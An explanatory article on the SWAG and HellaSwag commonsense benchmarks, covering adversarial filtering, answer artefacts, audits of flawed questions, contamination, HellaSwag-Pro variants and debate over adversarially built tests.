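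Fine-tuning accounts for only part of BERT's success on SWAG. BERT passed the best ELMo system after training on just 64 SWAG questions, but needed about 16,000 to approach human accuracy. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested models without any SWAG training, scoring each ending by its likelihood. BERT-Large got 68.3% and RoBERTa-Large 76.1%. These models could not have learned SWAG's quirks from its training set. But pretraining teaches a model to give clumsy text a low probability, so they could reject many machine-written endings for their wording alone.

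### Why filtering could not remove the clues

Adversarial filtering picks the most deceptive endings from a pool, so the quality of the pool limits how deceptive the chosen endings can be. To find out how much of the problem came from SWAG's pool, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on video captions with BERT-Large in place of SWAG's four small style networks. They compared wrong endings generated by SWAG's LSTM with wrong endings generated by a GPT model they had fine-tuned on the captions.

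Even when a strong classifier chose the replacements from the LSTM's endings, BERT's accuracy at finding the human ending stopped falling at about 75%. With GPT's endings, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A better filter on the same endings would therefore not have fixed SWAG.

Better generated endings alone didn't make the task hard for BERT-Large either. Zellers and colleagues filtered GPT's endings to how-to articles with classifiers of different strengths, then tested BERT-Large on each resulting set. Filtering with SWAG's style networks lowered its accuracy only slightly, and with BERT-Base as the filter, it still scored 63%. The wrong endings were hard for BERT-Large only when the generator was good and the filter was about as strong as BERT-Large itself.

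### How HellaSwag was built

HellaSwag's name adds "Harder Endings, Longer contexts, and Low-shot Activities" to SWAG's. It kept SWAG's ActivityNet video captions but replaced the film descriptions with 80,000 passages from WikiHow, a website of instructions on many subjects. GPT wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large filtered them, restarting from its pretrained weights in each round.

The filter worked less well on longer endings. On WikiHow, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because longer text gives a classifier more chances to detect a mistake. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, which they describe as a "Goldilocks zone" where GPT's endings are long enough for people to see that they are nonsense but short enough that BERT often picks them.

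The ActivityNet video captions were too short for GPT to write wrong endings that fooled BERT but not people. Before any human checking, BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%. On WikiHow, BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%. WikiHow's endings average 41 tokens and ActivityNet's 13, so GPT had about three times as much text in which to make an error that people could spot.

Crowd workers then checked the questions much as they had for SWAG, but in several rounds, and the researchers replaced generated endings that looked realistic. They kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending. This raised human accuracy on the caption questions to 94%. It also made those questions easier for BERT, because the endings that most often fooled BERT had often fooled people too and were removed. BERT scored 51.7% on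 the caption questions in the finished test set.

### HellaSwag's results in 2019

Half of HellaSwag's development and test questions come from categories of activity that are not in the training set, to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar situations. The table compares scores on the two benchmarks.

| System | SWAG | HellaSwag | HellaSwag, familiar categories | HellaSwag, new categories |
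|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 28.0 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 32.3 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 45.0 |
| People (five voting) | 88.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.7 |

People's lead over BERT-Large grew from 1.7 points on SWAG to 48.3 on HellaSwag. BERT-Large still scored highest of all the models, even though it had been used to filter the endings, so the endings chosen to be hard for BERT were also hard for the other models. The human score is less certain than the models' scores because it comes from 400 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points, and because the researchers had already selected questions on which workers agreed.

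Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT-Large on one benchmark and tested it on the other. A BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points below one trained on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow part of HellaSwag, the SWAG-trained model scored 28%, barely better than guessing. The HellaSwag-trained model scored about 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG, but it still got 69% on SWAG's film descriptions, a kind of text it had never trained on. They conclude that models hardly needed to learn general common sense to solve SWAG.

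The 34.6% score is good evidence that SWAG training didn't produce a general ability to predict events. The evidence would be stronger if HellaSwag hadn't chosen its wrong endings to fool BERT-Large, the model being tested.

Likelihood scores show a similar bias against the model that wrote the endings. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT beat the smallest GPT-2, a model of about the same size, by 60.3% to 52.2% on SWAG. On HellaSwag's video captions, the only part of that dataset they used, GPT scored 26.1%, about what guessing would give, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 30.0%. GPT wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and probably rated them as likely.

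### How models score on HellaSwag now

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of the models they tested. By that curve, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours on a single fast graphics card, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods improved.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested three recent models on all 10,042 development questions, without examples or fine-tuning. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses between options and doesn't write text. The other two are downloadable.

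| Model | HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| Jev | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.9 |
| People (development set, 2019) | 95.7 |

Jev and Qwen match people within the human score's margin of error. Each model's score is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so HellaSwag no longer separates Jev from Qwen. It still separates both from the much smaller Gemma, and it clearly separates small models from each other. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports 67.5% for the billion-parameter OLMo 2, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and 48.6% for its own model, pretrained on 400 billion.

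Contamination may have raised the top scores. Deußer and colleagues can't rule it out, because Jev's training data are secret. On MMLU, Jev does better on questions that need calculation than on the others, while both open models do worse on them. The researchers think the most likely reason is that Jev was exposed to MMLU's questions in training, and they advise caution about its results on other long-established English benchmarks. A model could also have learned many of HellaSwag's answers from ordinary web text without encountering the benchmark, because two-thirds of its development questions come from WikiHow, a public website, and their correct endings are sentences from that site.

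### An audit of the questions

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues examined the whole development set in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, since revised). They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each question with the official answer marked, along with a list of possible flaws to check. Two sets of human annotations on a sample of the questions agreed with Gemini about as often as they agreed with each other.

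| Flaw | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is implausible in itself | 85.1% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in a wrong ending | 68.6% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the context | 30.9% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the right ending | 24.1% |
| More than one ending is right | 8.0% |
| The official answer is not the best one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Edwin Chen had earlier checked 300 questions and reported in a 2023 blog post that 36% contained errors.

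The largest figure in the table, 85.1%, depends on what counts as a flaw. HellaSwag aimed for wrong endings that people would find ridiculous, so by its standard many of these might be successes. Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should be a sensible sentence that fails only because it doesn't suit the context. Otherwise a model can find the right ending by picking the best-written one. Their position is stronger for a test of common sense, because the context describes the event.

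The last two rows matter more for the top scores. A careful reader who missed every question with a bad official answer and half of those with several right answers would score about 95%, close to the scores of people, Jev and Qwen. If Gemini's counts are roughly right, errors in the benchmark account for much of the gap between these models and 100%.

Ending length is another clue. The right ending is often longer than the generated ones, and models tend to give longer text a higher average probability per word because later words have more context. Llama 3.2, a billion-parameter model from Meta, answered 72% of questions correctly when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

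### Answers without the question

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the context and the activity label from every question and tested ten models again. In another version, they replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. The table shows results for four of the models, scored by the probability of each ending. The first two columns are sums from the paper's breakdown of the answers.

| Model | Accuracy with the context | Accuracy without it | Same answer both times |
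|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87% | 65% | 74% |

Across all the tests, about 68% of the answers stayed the same when the context was removed. All ten models got the same 18% of the questions right without the context. If they had been guessing independently, all ten would have been right on only about one question in a million, so those endings contain clues that any competent language model picks up.

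Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, which goes a little too far. An unchanged answer may be wrong both times, as it was on 26% of the questions for Llama. It also doesn't prove that the model ignored the context, because the right ending may be the most sensible one with or without it. The accuracy columns are easier to interpret. The context added 22 points for each of the larger models, and without it OLMo 2 kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. BERT kept four-fifths on SWAG, but it was trained on the endings alone and OLMo 2 was not, so comparing the two fractions doesn't show that HellaSwag's endings reveal less about the answer.

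They doubt that contamination explains the result, since models repeated their wrong answers too, and questions with unchanged answers were no closer to HellaSwag's training examples than other questions were. They also ran their tests on other benchmarks with Google's Gemma 3, using a program they called BenCheck. Without the question, accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 79.2% to 64.6%. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge with two options per question, it fell less, from 86.4% to 77.1%. On WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles, it fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, about what guessing gives. WinoGrande's two options are usually single words, so they offer much less style to exploit.

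Chizhov and colleagues still think engineers can learn something from HellaSwag scores, as one result among several, but not enough to pick the model with the best common sense.

### HellaSwag-Pro

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed the form of the questions but kept the knowledge they test. It started with 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and made seven variants of each, for a total of 11,200. A language model wrote 24,260 variants, and people checked them and discarded more than half.

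In one original question a woman grips a barbell, and the right ending is that she "stands and lifts the weight over her head". These are three of its variants:

- **Reversed:** the question gives the lift, and the model chooses the scene that most probably came before it.
- **Negated:** the sentence now begins "The lady will not", so the least plausible of the old endings, "swings and lands in her arms", becomes the right answer.
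- **Unanswerable:** the woman realises that she has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout, so the right answer is a new option saying that none of the others fits.

The other four involve rewording the question, identifying the cause of an event, putting sentences in order, and changing the story so that a different ending is correct. The table gives English results.

| | Original questions | Variants |
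|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 72.5 | 41.3 |

All 41 models did worse on the variants, while people did slightly better. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had not really understood the knowledge behind the original questions.

Some of the drop comes from how the models were tested. On negated questions the models averaged 9.0%, far worse than guessing. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each ending, and after "The lady will not" a natural phrase about lifting is far more probable than the ungrammatical "swings and lands in her arms". When the open models were given three worked examples and could reason in writing, their average on the English variants rose from 44% to 62%. GPT-4o wrote out its answers from the start, so the scoring method does not explain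 its loss of 18 points.

*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later automated the production of such variants with two small fine-tuned models, one to write them and one to check them. On the resulting test, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters dropped from 71.5% to 35.7%. The checking model was right on about 90% of the cases it was tested on, so some of the variants are probably faulty. *SAGE* also gives 9% as GPT-4o's accuracy on negated questions, but in HellaSwag-Pro that figure is the average over all the models. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results can't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

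### Should benchmarks be built to defeat current models?

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag, and proposed that researchers then build another dataset in the same format, with the best available model writing the wrong endings and another strong model filtering them. They distinguished the task, predicting what happens next, from any one dataset that tests it. They would consider the task solved only when nobody could build a new dataset that was easy for people and hard for models.

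The HellaSwag-Pro project tried something similar in Chinese. A model from 2024 wrote contexts and endings, other models tested them, and people removed wrong endings that were too hard for humans to reject. People scored 96.4% on the sampled questions and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 95.4%, a gap of one point compared with 48 in 2019. The researchers aimed only to match the difficulty of the English HellaSwag, so the small gap doesn't prove that the plan has stopped working. But the plan depends on models that write nonsense people can spot, and as models write better, more of their "wrong" endings will be good ones.

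Bowman and Dahl object to the whole approach of collecting questions that current models fail. They accept that standard benchmarks are saturated and full of artefacts, but argue that this approach "is neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. It guarantees low scores while obscuring the abilities the test is meant to measure. It can also remove questions that test skills the task requires, if the model used as the filter already has those skills.

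Their other worry is that such a test rewards models for differing from the model used to filter it. If a test has 100 questions and its makers keep only the 10 that model A gets wrong, model A scores zero on the new test, while a model that was equally accurate on the original 100 but made different mistakes scores higher.

| Model | Errors on all 100 questions | Score on all 100 | Score on the 10 that A missed |
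|---|---|---|---|
| A, the filter | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 10, none shared with A | 90% | 100% |
| C | 5, all shared with A | 95% | 50% |

C is the best of the three invented models, but B scores highest on the filtered test because its mistakes differ from the filter's. Bowman and Dahl note that a developer could seek this advantage deliberately, for instance by not pretraining on the text used to pretrain the filter.

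The objection applies less directly to HellaSwag. HellaSwag replaced wrong endings and did not select questions by whether BERT failed them, so it didn't drop a topic just because BERT had mastered it. But the choice of filter can still affect which models look good, as in the comparison of GPT with BERT-Base.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on four datasets, including MNLI. They filtered each dataset separately with each of 18 pretrained models. To do this, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's representations of the text and discarded the questions that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

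Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI's full development set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The rankings also changed with the filter. Apart from the weakest models, which could not fall further, almost every model lost several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none gained any.

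On MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each question, stronger filters kept more questions the labellers disagreed on. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter can't separate these cases. On the two multiple-choice tests of common sense, which are closer to HellaSwag, better models still tended to rank higher.

These experiments support Zellers and colleagues on difficulty, since a filtered test gives strong models room to improve, and Bowman and Dahl on comparison, since the test's ranking of models depends partly on who built it. Models still have room to improve on ANLI, a set of NLI questions that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, Jev scored 73.9% on it and Qwen 74.0%, about 21 points below their HellaSwag scores. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from disputed labels. Phang and colleagues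 advise testing many models on such datasets and never judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. By that reasoning, BERT-Large's 47.3% probably made HellaSwag look harder than it was.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for ordinary benchmarks as an alternative to adversarial construction, and say that no existing test of a difficult, wide-ranging language task meets all four. The last column of the table applies the criteria to HellaSwag, using the evidence above.

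| Criterion | What it requires | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clearly better score means a model is better at the task itself | Models do far better than guessing from the endings alone |
| Reliable annotation | Labels are correct, and ambiguous questions are removed or handled fairly | About 9% of questions have several right answers or a doubtful official one |
| Statistical power | The test can detect any difference between models that matters | About 10,000 test questions, enough to detect gaps of roughly 0.6 points between top models |
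| Discouraging bias | The test reveals harmful social biases and doesn't reward them | Its score measures accuracy only |

The figure for statistical power assumes that, when two models are compared, exactly one of them is right on 4% of the questions. HellaSwag does best on statistical power and worst on validity, and adding more questions of the same kind would not improve its validity.

To improve validity, Bowman and Dahl suggest starting with crowd-written questions and having experts add examples that fill gaps or cancel out artefacts. Small changes to the crowd work can also help, such as paying a bonus for examples that avoid overused words. They would discard ambiguous questions or ask models to predict how people's answers divide. They would measure bias with extra test sets that researchers must report beside the main score. SuperGLUE already required entrants to run a test of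 gender bias, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE test results omitted that score.

The direct approach is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 questions, each labelled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work. SWAG's 113,000 questions cost $23,000. Bowman and Dahl argue that researchers should weigh the higher cost against the time and computing power they waste when their tests can't show whether a new model is better.
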